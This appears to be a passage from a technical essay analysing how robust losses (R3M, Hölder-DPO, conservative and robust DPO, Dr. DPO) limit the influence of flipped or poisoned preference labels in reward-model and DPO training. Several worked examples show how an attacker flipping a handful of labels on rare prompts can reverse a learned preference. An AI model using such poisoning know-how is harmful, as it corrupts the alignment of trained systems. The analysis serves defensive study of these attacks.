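If the model scores the response labelled worse 10 points higher than the other, the loss is 10.00005 and the residual is 0.99995. At 20 points, the loss roughly doubles but the residual stays just below 1. For strongly contradicted labels, the loss therefore grows almost linearly, as Huber's does, and the pull never exceeds the length of $v$. Ordinary reward-model training already caps the residual in the way that Huber's loss does for least squares.

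*When Distance Distracts* (2025) finds the same split in neural reward models, where the gradient separates into a prediction error and a factor that depends on the distance between the two responses' final-layer representations. When prediction errors are equal, pairs with distant representations get stronger updates than pairs with close ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the prediction error vanishes as the model becomes confident, and calls this implicit hard-example mining. It says that gradients are largest for pairs with similar scores, but the prediction error for those pairs is only about one half, while it is close to 1 for pairs that the model confidently ranks against their label.

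### Why there is no residual scale

Suppose an annotator perceives the reward gap between two responses with some random error and picks whichever response seems better. Let the true gap be $\theta^\top u$, where $u$ is the first response's features minus the second's, and let the error be $s$ times a standard logistic variable. The annotator then picks the first response with probability

$$\sigma\left(\frac{\theta^\top u}{s}\right).$$

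Doubling both $\theta$ and $s$ leaves every probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine only the ratio $\theta/s$ and cannot separate a strong preference judged carelessly from a weak one judged carefully. The Bradley-Terry formula sets $s = 1$ by convention. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, write the slopes of a logistic regression as a direction divided by a noise level, so the noise level is the reciprocal of the slope vector's length. Fixing the scale first, as an MM-estimator does, would mean fixing the length of the reward vector before estimating its direction.

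The fitted probabilities already imply how large the residuals should be, because an outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so the residuals don't supply a scale either. *Robust Inference with Binary Data* (Victoria-Feser, 2002) divides each residual by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives the Pearson residual, and caps the result. If $p$ is now the probability of the recorded label, the Pearson residual is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which has no upper limit. Capping it at $c$ multiplies the pull of an unlikely label by about $c\sqrt{p}$. The pull then falls towards zero as the label becomes less likely, so a Huber-type cap on this residual acts like a redescending loss.

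Unlike binary comparisons, numerical ratings give errors a size in rating points that can be estimated from the data. Suppose annotators score single responses from 1 to 10 and the reward model predicts the scores. If a robust first fit gives a scale of 0.8 points, a score that is 4 points off is 5 scale units away. This is beyond the bisquare's cutoff of 4.685, so the score has no influence on the fit. The guarantees and weaknesses of linear regression apply directly to such a model if its features are fixed. They also matter when training penalizes large weights. *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators* (2015) concludes that, with such penalties, Huber's loss handles vertical outliers but only bounded losses resist leverage points. As in the unpenalized case, that resistance depends on the leverage points having large residuals.

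### Outliers shrink the slopes

One bad observation can send a least squares estimate to infinity. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck proved that in logistic regression, bad observations can instead drive the slopes to zero. Their model has an intercept and $p-1$ slopes, and their attacker adds observations with arbitrary explanatory variables and either outcome. They assume that the $n$ original observations overlap, meaning that no plane separates the two outcomes.

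Their first theorem bounds the length of the estimated coefficient vector for any number $m$ of added outliers. With all coefficients at zero, every observation has probability one half and loss $\log 2$, so the total loss is $(n+m)\log 2$. Because the original data overlap, every direction of the coefficient vector puts at least one original observation on the wrong side by at least a fixed amount $\delta$. If the vector has length $B$, the loss from this observation alone is more than $B\delta$. The best fit's total loss cannot exceed the loss at zero, so its length is at most $(n+m)\log 2/\delta$, wherever the outliers are.

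The second theorem shows that $2(p-1)$ outliers are enough to bring all the slopes as close to zero as the attacker likes. For each explanatory variable, the attacker adds two observations at the same distant point, one with each outcome. Unless the slopes are nearly zero, the fit either is confident at one of these points, where one of the two outcomes contradicts it, or badly misfits an original observation. Either mistake costs more than the whole dataset does at zero. The breakdown point is therefore at most

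$$\frac{2(p-1)}{n + 2(p-1)},$$

which tends to zero as $n$ grows. The usual standard errors grow when an estimate goes to infinity but not when it shrinks to zero, so Croux and colleagues consider this failure harder to detect.

A small example shows why the slope shrinks. Suppose 100 comparisons have the same feature difference of length 1, with 75 labels favouring one response and 25 the other. The fitted coefficient is $\log 3 = 1.10$. Adding one comparison in the same direction with the minority label lowers the coefficient to 0.62 if its feature difference has length 10, to −0.01 at length 100, and to −0.004 at length 1,000. The added comparison strongly lowers the coefficient only while the model predicts the opposite label. Once the coefficient is slightly negative, the long feature difference produces a large margin in favour of the comparison's label, so the comparison no longer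 pushes the coefficient down.

For reward models, these theorems leave out three things:

- **Direction.** Croux and colleagues count an estimate as broken only if its length goes to zero or infinity. The direction of the slope vector cannot break down in this sense, because directions have no extreme value. But the direction decides which of two responses gets the higher reward, so a reward vector that points exactly the wrong way would not count as broken.
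- **Flips.** A label flip replaces an observation instead of adding one. Croux and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Christmann that replacing all the observations in the overlap sends any sensible estimate to infinity. In the example, flipping the 25 minority labels makes all 100 agree, and the coefficient has no finite value.
- **Large models.** If the feature differences are linearly independent, which is possible only with at least as many features as comparisons, some weight vector fits every label. The overlap assumption then fails even without an attacker.

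### One outlier among 40 observations, and 11 among 111

Croux and colleagues illustrate their theorems with 39 observations from an experiment on vaso-constriction, a narrowing of the blood vessels in the fingers after a person breathes in. The explanatory variables are the logarithms of the volume and rate of the inhaled air. The ordinary fit has slopes of 5.220 and 4.631. They add one observation at $(s, s)$ with the outcome "constriction" and vary $s$. When $s$ is large and positive, the fit already predicts constriction, so the slopes barely change. When $s$ is large and negative, the fit predicts no constriction, and this single bad leverage point drives the slopes towards zero. The share of correctly classified observations can then fall close to the 50% expected from guessing.

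Their remedy is to fit only observations whose explanatory variables are not unusual. The minimum covariance determinant method finds the least spread-out three quarters of the data and measures every observation's distance relative to that spread. An observation gets weight 0 if its squared distance exceeds the 97.5% point of the chi-squared distribution with $p-1$ degrees of freedom, and weight 1 otherwise. With these weights, the added point has hardly any effect unless $s$ is so near the original data that the point looks ordinary.

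In a simulation, they drew 1,000 samples of 100 observations each from a model with an intercept of 0.2, two slopes of 0.1414, and explanatory variables with variance 10. They then added 11 outliers whose explanatory variables had variance 100 and whose outcomes were the opposite of what the model generated.

| | Clean, ordinary | Clean, weighted | 11 outliers, ordinary | 11 outliers, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
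| Intercept: bias | 0.0047 | 0.0091 | −0.0411 | −0.0041 |
| Intercept: mean squared error | 0.0453 | 0.0590 | 0.0400 | 0.0525 |
| First slope: bias | 0.0033 | 0.0059 | −0.1188 | −0.0053 |
| First slope: mean squared error | 0.0055 | 0.0103 | 0.0169 | 0.0083 |
| Second slope: bias | 0.0071 | 0.0096 | −0.1164 | −0.0063 |
| Second slope: mean squared error | 0.0048 | 0.0094 | 0.0161 | 0.0078 |
| Original observations classified correctly | 63.76% | 63.39% | 59.35% | 63.46% |

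With outliers, the ordinary fit shrinks both slopes by more than 80% on average. The errors imply that the estimated slopes have a standard deviation of about 0.05 across samples, twice their average size, so a slope probably had the wrong sign in many samples. The weighted fit stays nearly unbiased.

On clean data, however, the weights almost double the mean squared error of the slopes, although Croux and colleagues describe the two methods as almost equivalent there. Distant points at a right angle to the slope vector have a fitted probability of one half and carry a lot of information about the slopes. Croux and colleagues argue that dropping good leverage points is harmless, because a distant observation with the expected outcome has almost no residual and so hardly affects the fit. This is true of points far out along the slope vector, but not of those at a right angle to it.

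### Bounded losses for two-valued outcomes

Bianco and Yohai proposed a bounded loss for logistic regression in 1996. Bianco, Boente and Chebi (2019), in *Penalized robust estimators in logistic regression with applications to sparse models*, give its general form. The ordinary loss of a comparison, $-\log\sigma(m)$, goes through a function $\rho$ that levels off, and a correction term is added:

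$$\rho\big(-\log\sigma(m)\big) + G\big(\sigma(m)\big) + G\big(\sigma(-m)\big), \qquad G(t) = \int_0^t \rho'(-\log u)\,du.$$

The correction is necessary because honest annotators often give unlikely labels. In the 75–25 example with $\rho(t) = 1 - e^{-t}$, the uncorrected loss on each comparison is one minus the fitted probability of its label. If $p$ is the fitted probability of the majority label, the total uncorrected loss is $75(1-p) + 25p$. This is smallest at $p = 1$, where the coefficient is infinite and a quarter of the annotators are treated as mistaken. With the correction, each loss becomes the squared residual plus a constant, and the minimum is at $p = 0.75$, the observed majority share.

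This correction also limits what the loss can do. Suppose a robust loss multiplies the ordinary pull by $w_1$ if the label is the first of the two possible ones and by $w_0$ if it is the second, and let these labels have true probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. If $v$ is the feature difference under the first label, the average pull at the true weights is

$$p(1-p)(w_1 - w_0)\,v.$$

For the estimate to be correct on clean data, this must be zero for every comparison, so $w_1 = w_0$. The formulas of Bianco and colleagues confirm this, since their weight depends on the size of the margin but not on the label. A corrected loss can give less weight to comparisons where the model is confident, but it gives a false label the same weight as it would the true one.

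Trimming has the same problem. Čížek (2006) shows in *Trimmed Likelihood-based Estimation in Binary Regression Models* that dropping the observations with the least likely outcomes tends to leave data that a plane can separate. In the 75–25 example, removing the 25 worst-fitting comparisons leaves 75 that agree perfectly, and the coefficient goes to infinity. His alternative drops observations whose less likely outcome has a low probability, whether or not that outcome occurred. This gives consistent estimates, but it removes confident predictions and keeps all observations with probabilities near one half.

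A loss that levels off can also have its minimum at infinity even when the ordinary logistic fit is finite. Croux and Haesbroeck (2003), in *Implementing the Bianco and Yohai estimator for logistic regression*, choose $\rho$ so that the robust estimate exists exactly when the ordinary one does. The slope of their $\rho$ is constant up to a threshold and then falls as $e^{-\sqrt t}$. They show that the resulting estimate's influence function is still unbounded, and they bound it by multiplying each observation's loss by a leverage weight. In current software, RobStatTM's *Bianco and Yohai estimator for logistic regression* function also starts from a leverage-weighted logistic fit, and a second RobStatTM function keeps the weights in the final fit as well.

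### At right angles to the reward

The unbounded influence comes from comparisons about which the model is undecided. Estimators based on the density power divergence, a measure of the mismatch between a model and data, show this clearly. Basu, Ghosh and colleagues (2016), in *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models*, derive the estimating equations. If $p$ is the fitted probability of the recorded label, the pull is

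$$(1-p)\,\big[p^\lambda(1-p) + p(1-p)^\lambda\big]\,v.$$

The weight exponent $\lambda$ controls the robustness, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary logistic regression. When the model assigns the recorded label a very low probability $p$, the bracketed term is close to $p^\lambda$. Redescending losses for preference data, such as Hölder-DPO, also rely on the recorded label having a low probability.

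Suppose the reward coefficients are $(2, 0)$, a flipped pair has a feature difference of length 10, and $\lambda = 0.5$. If the feature difference lies along the reward direction, the correct response's reward is higher by 20. The recorded label has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, and the pull falls from about 10 under the ordinary loss to 0.0005. If the feature difference is $(0, 10)$, the two responses have equal rewards, so both labels have probability one half and the pull falls only from 5 to 3.5.

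| Angle between feature difference and reward direction | Length 10, ordinary loss | Length 10, exponent 0.5 | Length 100, ordinary loss | Length 100, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10.0 | 0.0005 | 100 | below 0.001 |
| 60° | 10.0 | 0.07 | 100 | below 0.001 |
| 80° | 9.7 | 1.9 | 100 | below 0.001 |
| 87° | 7.4 | 4.4 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 90° | 5.0 | 3.5 | 50 | 35 |

If $v$ is at a right angle to the weights, making it ten times as long makes a flipped pair pull ten times as hard. Other losses that depend only on the margin have the same weakness. At a margin of zero, the pull is the slope of the loss times the length of $v$. A designer can't set that slope to zero, because all margins are zero when the weights are zero, and training from there would never begin.

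Even the reduction from 5 to 3.5 brings no real gain, because the rest of the data also resists the corrupted point less. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the bracket reaches its maximum of 0.707 when $p$ is one half, so every other comparison loses at least as large a share of its pull. The influence function divides the pull of the corrupted point by the resistance of the rest of the data, which also shrinks to at most 0.707 of its former value. A vanishingly small share of flipped pairs at a right angle therefore shifts the fitted reward along their own feature difference at least as far as under the ordinary loss.

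In a model with many features, nearly right angles are common. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the reward direction. A feature difference of length 10 would give a margin of only about 0.3 in this example, and a flipped pair would pull by 4.0 instead of 5.8. Real feature differences are not random, so the actual angles must be measured.

Annotator noise also weakens the protection along the reward direction. If annotators are four times as noisy, the coefficients are $(0.5, 0)$ instead of $(2, 0)$. The flipped pair along the reward direction then contradicts a margin of only 5, and its pull is 0.87. The noise level therefore affects how well a redescending loss works, even though we cannot estimate it separately from the size of the reward using comparisons.

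Miron, Poilane and Cantoni (2022), in *Robust polytomous logistic regression*, which covers outcomes with two or more categories, prove that the influence function of these estimators is unbounded whenever there are at least two explanatory variables. Along the boundaries between categories, influence grows in proportion to the length of the vector of explanatory variables. Castilla (2024), in *A new robust approach for the polytomous logistic regression model*, proves that influence is also unbounded for a related family of estimators, using a sequence of ever more distant points at which one category keeps a probability of exactly one half. Basu and colleagues seem to disagree, since they plot the influence function for two explanatory variables with slopes of 1 and 1 and find it small even for bad leverage points. But they look at points where both variables become very large together,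 which is the direction of the slope vector, and not at points such as $(t, -t)$, where the fitted probability stays at one half however large $t$ is.

If only the labels can change, proving that a new preference loss has bounded influence also doesn't distinguish it from the ordinary loss. Basu and colleagues note that with fixed explanatory variables, the influence of a wrong outcome is bounded for every $\lambda$, including $\lambda = 0$, because there are only two outcomes. The breakdown point could be more informative, and *Asymptotic breakdown point analysis of the minimum density power divergence estimator* (2025) derives a lower bound on it for density power estimators with fixed explanatory variables.

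### Which errors each remedy handles

Redescending losses help when false labels contradict a pattern established by many other observations. Castilla used data on 145 patients, classified as normal, chemically diabetic or overtly diabetic from two measurements. The ordinary fit misclassified 9 patients. When 14 overt diabetics were labelled "normal", it misclassified 29, and a density power fit with exponent 0.7 reduced this to 17. The same number of errors did far less harm when spread across randomly chosen patients. Castilla relabelled 14 such patients in each of 200 datasets, and the ordinary fit misclassified only 11.7 and 9.7 patients on average under two different relabelling schemes.

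With distant observations, a loss that depends only on residuals does worse than one that also uses leverage weights. Victoria-Feser simulated samples of 100 with two explanatory variables and replaced some values of one variable with 10, more than three times as far out as almost all the others. She compared the ordinary fit, a fit with capped Pearson residuals, a fit with the same cap and leverage weights, and the most efficient estimator with bounded influence. When the slopes were 1 and 3 and at least 3% of the data were contaminated, only the fit with both the cap and the weights estimated the affected slope without bias.

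Miron and colleagues separated the two kinds of error in samples of 500 with three categories. When they changed only outcomes, the efficiencies of all the estimators were within 0.05 of each other, so robust methods offered little benefit. When they also multiplied the explanatory variables of the same observations by 5, the ordinary fit's efficiency fell from 1 to 0.6 at 1% contamination and to below 0.2 at more than 5%. The density power estimator did better than the ordinary fit. But both it and leverage weights alone were clearly worse than an estimator that combined leverage weights with a residual cap, whose efficiency barely changed below 5% contamination.

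Leverage weights have a blind spot at moderate distances. Čížek shifted 5% of the observations by 1.5 or by 5 units in each of two standard normal variables and gave them the wrong outcome. The biases were:

| Fit | Clean data | Shift of 1.5 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic | 0.099 | 0.764 | 1.396 |
| Ordinary, leverage weights | 0.103 | 0.792 | 0.077 |
| Bianco-Yohai | 0.109 | 0.600 | 0.960 |
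| Bianco-Yohai, leverage weights | 0.111 | 0.626 | 0.093 |

The weights remove almost all of the bias from distant outliers but none of it from moderate ones, which are too close for the weights to exclude. In a separate test, Čížek placed 10% of the data at a single point along the slope direction, and the bias of the unweighted Bianco-Yohai fit rose steadily as he moved the point outward, up to a distance of 5. This much contamination can flatten the fit, and a flatter fit gives the false labels a higher probability, so the loss discounts them less.

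### When the corrupted comparisons are the only data

All these losses need other comparisons that contradict the false label. Suppose that only three of 10,000 comparisons have a nonzero second entry in their feature difference, and that all three have $v = (0, 10)$ and a false label. As with the lone comparison about a chemical formula, no other data determine the second coefficient, and without a penalty training increases it for as long as it runs. With a small penalty of $0.05\,\theta_2^2$ added to the summed loss, the coefficient stops growing but still has the wrong sign. The ordinary fit stops at $\theta_2 = 0.62$ and gives each false label a probability of 99.8%, while the fit with exponent 0.5 stops at 0.44 and gives each a probability of 98.8%.

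The three false labels have residuals of 0.002 and 0.012. An uncorrupted comparison on which annotators split 75–25 has a residual of 0.25 or 0.75, so residuals make the corrupted comparisons look cleaner than most uncorrupted ones.

Honest comparisons help only if they outweigh the corrupted ones in the same direction. With five honest and six corrupted comparisons of equal length and no penalty, the fit gives the false labels a probability of 6/11. The corrupted comparisons then have a residual of 0.455 and the honest ones 0.545, so a rule that drops the worst-fitting comparisons would drop the honest ones first. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, the attacker needs only these six, or 0.06%.

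A penalty combined with features of limited length gives a formal bound on influence. *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) gives conditions for such bounds for a class of methods that includes a form of logistic regression. *On the Robustness of Regularized Pairwise Learning Methods Based on Kernels* (Christmann and Zhou, 2015) extends this kind of result to learning from pairs, provided that both the loss and the features are suitable. However, the bound can be too loose to be useful. If the average loss has a penalty of $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ and no feature difference is longer than $R$, the influence under the logistic loss is at most $2R/\alpha$. In the example with three false labels, $\alpha$ is $10^{-5}$ and $R$ is 10, so for three comparisons in 10,000 the bound allows a change of 600,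 while the actual coefficient is 0.62.

No loss can solve this problem, because the data don't show whether someone flipped the three labels. The dataset is the same if the true second coefficient is 0.5 and the labels are uncorrupted, or if it is −0.5 and all three have been flipped. Any fitting method therefore returns the same coefficient in both cases and is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. A leverage weight or a strong penalty can limit the error to about 0.5 in both cases by pulling the coefficient towards zero, but the reward model then learns almost nothing from the three labels when they are uncorrupted.

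## What the losses proposed for noisy preferences are proved to bound

Most losses proposed for noisy preference data change only how a comparison's pull depends on its margin $m$. If the loss is $\ell(m)$, the pull is

$$g(m)\,v, \qquad g(m) = -\ell'(m),$$

where $v$ is the feature difference or, in a neural network, the gradient of the margin. (For DPO, both $m$ and $v$ include the constant $\beta$.) Ordinary training has $g(m) = 1 - \sigma(m)$, and the designer of a new loss can choose a different $g$ but has no control over $v$.

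All the losses in this section except one have a bounded $g$, but none has $g(0) = 0$ in normal use. The pull of a comparison at right angles to the reward therefore still grows in proportion to $v$, so none of these losses has bounded influence unless a further assumption limits $v$. Their published guarantees concern other things, such as flips at a constant rate, the average error over the training data, or the limit of extreme margins.

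### Losses built around a flip rate

Write $L(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary loss. Conservative DPO treats each label as wrong with a small probability $c$. Its loss, as *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) gives it, is

$$(1-c)\,L(m) + c\,L(-m), \qquad g(m) = 1 - c - \sigma(m).$$

With $c = 0.1$, the pull reaches zero when the model gives the label a probability of 90%, and reverses above that. A false label that no other comparison contradicts can raise its margin only to $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, while ordinary training would keep raising it.

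Robust DPO starts from a similar assumption but has the opposite effect on such a label. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed it in 2024 for labels that flip at random with a known probability $\varepsilon$ below one half. Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, restate the loss as

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad g(m) = 1 - \sigma(m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

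This loss is unbiased because its average over the random flips equals the ordinary loss on the clean labels. But each comparison pulls the model harder towards its recorded label than in ordinary training. This extra pull doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident, so the loss has no lower bound.

The two losses also differ in how much damage one flip does. A flip changes the sign of both $m$ and $v$, so it changes the pull from $g(m)v$ to $-g(-m)v$, a shift of

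$$\big[g(m) + g(-m)\big]\,v.$$

The bracket is 1 for ordinary DPO, which the poisoning attacks described earlier exploit. It is $1 - 2c$ for conservative DPO and $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ for robust DPO. If $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.4, flipping one label shifts the pull by $0.2v$ under conservative DPO and by $5v$ under robust DPO. Robust DPO's amplification is harmless on average when flips are random, because it amplifies correct labels too, but it multiplies the damage when an attacker chooses which labels to flip.

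### R3M as a Huber-type loss

R3M, the method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, gives each comparison its own correction $\delta$, which is added to the margin at a price of $\lambda$ per unit, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The idea is that only corrupted comparisons will need a correction large enough to be worth the price. For a given margin, the best correction solves

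$$\min_{\delta \ge 0}\; -\log\sigma(m + \delta) + \lambda\delta.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $1 - \sigma(m+\delta) = \lambda$, so the corrected margin is $\tau = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. If the margin is already above $\tau$, the correction is zero. Otherwise it is $\tau - m$, which matches the closed form in the R3M paper. Substituting it back eliminates $\delta$:

$$\ell(m) = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(m) & m \ge \tau,\\ -\log(1-\lambda) + \lambda(\tau - m) & m < \tau, \end{cases} \qquad g(m) = \min\big(1 - \sigma(m),\, \lambda\big).$$

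R3M is therefore logistic regression with the residual capped at $\lambda$. Its loss, like Huber's, becomes linear for badly fitted observations. The logistic loss already caps the residual at 1, so R3M only lowers the cap.

The lower cap distorts the fit on clean data. In the earlier example with 100 identical comparisons and a 75–25 split, the correct coefficient is 1.10. With $\lambda = 0.1$, each minority label pulls by 0.1, and the fit balances only when each of the 75 majority labels has a residual of 0.033. The coefficient is then 3.37, and the model gives the majority response a probability of 97%. R3M still ranks the two responses correctly, but it exaggerates the difference because it treats honest disagreement as corruption.

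The cap also does not help against a corrupted comparison that the model has already fitted. The three false labels in the previous section, which no other data contradicted, ended with residuals of 0.002. For any $\lambda$ above that, R3M does not correct them and returns the same wrong coefficient as ordinary training.

Winsorized DPO, later renamed *CompassDPO* (2026), acts on the same tail of the data. (Winsorizing moves extreme values in to a cutoff instead of deleting them.) The method applies an adaptive soft cap to high-loss comparisons and weakens updates that conflict with the direction of preference the model is learning. It identifies both by DPO's own margin, so it too cannot identify a false label that the model has already fitted.

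### What R3M's theorem measures

The theorem for R3M treats the reward of every prompt-response pair as a separate unknown. Let $d$ be the number of such pairs, $s$ the number of corrupted comparisons among $n$, and $e_i$ the error in the estimated reward difference for comparison $i$. With overwhelming probability,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e_i^2 + \frac1n\lVert\hat\delta - \delta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{4}{\kappa^2}\left(\frac{4s}{n} + \frac{C_0\,d}{n}\right),$$

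where $\delta^*$ contains the true corruptions, $C_0$ is a constant, and $\kappa$ depends on assumed limits $B$ on the squared length of the reward vector and $C$ on the size of each corruption. If $s$ is no larger than $d$, the bound shrinks at the same rate as it would with clean data. The paper concludes that the learned reward can be as accurate as one learned without outliers.

But the first term is an average over the training comparisons, so a rare prompt has little effect on it. If the reward difference is wrong by 5 on one comparison in 10,000, the average squared error rises by only 0.0025.

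The constants make this worse. With $B = C = 1$, the formula for $\kappa$ gives 0.075, and the first part of the bound is about $2{,}800\,s/n$. If rewards stay within the assumed limit, the error in a reward difference cannot exceed 2.83. For a pair of responses that annotators compared $k$ times, the theorem therefore rules out no possible error unless $k$ exceeds about 350 times the number of corrupted labels in the whole dataset.

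Ordinary logistic regression with the same limit on the rewards satisfies a bound of the same form. At the true rewards, $s$ corrupted labels change the gradient of the average loss by at most the sum of $s$ feature differences, divided by $n$. The squared length of that change, measured relative to the spread of the data, is at most $s/n$ because the hat matrix never lengthens a vector. The curvature of the logistic loss then gives a bound on the average squared error that is also proportional to $s/n + d/n$. The theorem is thus evidence that a few wrong labels do little harm on average, but not that R3M reduces the harm.

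The R3M paper proposes treating data as outliers in regions where the true reward changes abruptly. It acknowledges that this improves learning elsewhere but not in those regions. Unusual prompts may well fall in such regions, and their correct labels would be discounted along with the incorrect ones.

### Two opposite uses of distributional robustness

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) normally minimizes the worst average loss over all distributions close to the observed data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses it because preferences differ between regions, demographic groups and periods. When closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the worst case weights each comparison by $\sigma(m)^{-1/\beta'}$ for some constant $\beta'$. A badly fitted comparison gets more weight, which makes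 sense if it represents a neglected group of users. But if its label is false, its pull grows without limit as the margin falls, because this is the one case in which $g$ is unbounded.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, reverse the direction. Their Dr. DPO chooses the nearby distribution with the highest log-likelihood, which is the best case, although they call it the worst. The resulting loss is

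$$-\beta'\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}\right), \qquad g(m) \propto \sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big(1-\sigma(m)\big).$$

A comparison now has little influence on training if the model assigns its label a low probability. With the default $\beta' = 1$, minimizing this loss over the whole dataset is the same as minimizing the average of $1 - \sigma(m)$, a bounded loss known as the sigmoid loss.

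Wu and colleagues also state a theorem that bounds the loss under an ideal distribution near the data by the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes as $n$ grows. If "loss" means the average logistic loss, this cannot hold for every nearby distribution. The observed distribution is one of them, and its average loss is never below the Dr. DPO loss and can be well above it. In their toy example, two comparisons have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, and $\beta'$ is 0.1. The average loss is 0.55, but the Dr. DPO loss is 0.17. Both values would be the same in a large dataset with equal numbers of each comparison, so the gap does not shrink as $n$ grows. Even if the theorem held, it would bound only the value of a loss, not how far one comparison can move the fitted weights.

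A narrower form of DRO applies the worst case only to the labels. Reversing a label changes the logistic loss by exactly $m$, so if a label's probability may be wrong by up to $\rho$, the worst case adds $\rho|m|$ to the loss. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) shows that its version is equivalent to DPO with a penalty on overconfidence where the preference signal is weak. This avoids the unlimited weights of the usual form, but it seems to protect least when an attacker's false label looks like a clear preference.

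### Symmetric losses and constant flip rates

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study losses for which $\ell(m) + \ell(-m)$ is constant. Examples are the sigmoid loss, the ramp loss (a straight slope between two flat parts) and the unhinged loss, $1 - m$. The sigmoid and ramp losses are bounded, but the unhinged loss is linear and has no lower limit.

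For all of them $g(m) = g(-m)$, so a flip exactly reverses a comparison's pull. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flips at random, the average pull of each comparison is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g(m)\,v - \varepsilon\,g(m)\,v = (1-2\varepsilon)\,g(m)\,v.$$

The flips shrink the weight of every comparison by the same factor, so the best reward function stays the same. The designer doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$, and the flips don't need to be equally common in both directions. Suppose an annotator sometimes favours the response from GPT-4 when the other is better, but never errs the other way. Nishimori and colleagues prove that, for comparisons, this one-sided error is equivalent to flipping both kinds of label at one averaged rate, because swapping the two responses also swaps the label.

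The flip rate must not depend on the prompt, however. If an attacker flips every label on a prompt that accounts for 0.1% of the data, the overall flip rate is 0.1%, but the factor $1 - 2\varepsilon$ is −1 for that prompt and 1 for the rest. The best-fitting reward function, if flexible enough, then ranks that prompt's responses in the wrong order.

A further theorem in the same paper shows that a reward which ranks all responses correctly leads to a policy with a higher average true reward than the reference model, if the responses are not all equally good and the reference model gives each of them some probability. To show that minimizing the loss produces such a ranking, Nishimori and colleagues also assume that every pair of responses has a positive probability of appearing in the data. They leave prompts out of their notation, but with prompts included, this assumption would cover every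 pair of responses to every prompt. It also describes unlimited data, whereas in an actual dataset a prompt with one comparison gets its ranking from that one label.

### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, set a higher standard: the influence of a flipped label should vanish as the label becomes more extreme. Ordinary DPO minimizes the KL divergence between the data distribution $p$ and the model $q$. They replace it by the Hölder divergence, which for $\gamma > 0$ is

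$$D(p\,\|\,q) = S_\gamma(p\,\|\,q) - S_\gamma(p\,\|\,p), \qquad S_\gamma(p\,\|\,q) = \phi\!\left(\frac{E_p[q^\gamma]}{E_q[q^\gamma]}\right)E_q[q^\gamma].$$

Here $\phi$ is a continuous function with $\phi(1) = -1$ and $\phi(h) \ge -h^{1+\gamma}$. They choose $\phi(h) = \gamma - (1+\gamma)h$, which gives the density power divergence of the previous section, because this choice also lets them estimate the share of wrong labels. The loss they train with is

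$$-(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^\gamma + \gamma\,\sigma(m)^{1+\gamma}, \qquad g(m) = \gamma(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^\gamma\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)^2.$$

This differs from the density power estimator for binary outcomes because the training loss leaves out the second term in that estimator's pull, which comes from the label the annotator did not choose. Fujisawa and colleagues list their coarse approximation of the divergence as a limitation.

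The omission matters when people honestly disagree. With the default $\gamma = 2$, the loss is $-3\sigma^2 + 2\sigma^3$, which satisfies the condition for a symmetric loss. It therefore has the same protection against flips at a constant rate. It also has the same defect as the sigmoid loss, because its minimum is at an infinite coefficient when the labels split 75–25. The method then searches for wrong labels among those with the lowest fitted probability, which here would be the 25 honest minority labels. Only $\gamma = 1$, which amounts to squaring the residual, recovers the correct 75%.

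The table gives $g(m)$ for a label that strongly conflicts with the model's prediction ($m = -5$), one for which the model scores both responses equally, and one that strongly agrees with the prediction. The last column uses the three unopposed false labels from before, with feature difference $(0, 10)$ and the same small penalty. The correct coefficient is negative.

| Loss | $g(m)$ | $m=-5$ | $m=0$ | $m=5$ | Loss bounded? | Fitted $\theta_2$ |
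|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic, DPO | $1-\sigma$ | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.007 | no | 0.62 |
| Conservative DPO, $c=0.1$ | $0.9-\sigma$ | 0.893 | 0.4 | −0.093 | no | 0.22 |
| Robust DPO, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $1.125-\sigma$ | 1.118 | 0.625 | 0.132 | no | 37.5 |
| R3M, $\lambda=0.1$ | $\min(1-\sigma,\,0.1)$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.007 | no | 0.62 |
| Sigmoid (Dr. DPO with $\beta'=1$, up to a common factor) | $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.007 | yes | 0.62 |
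| Unhinged | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | 300 |
| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma=2$ | $6\sigma^2(1-\sigma)^2$ | 0.0003 | 0.375 | 0.0003 | yes | 0.42 |

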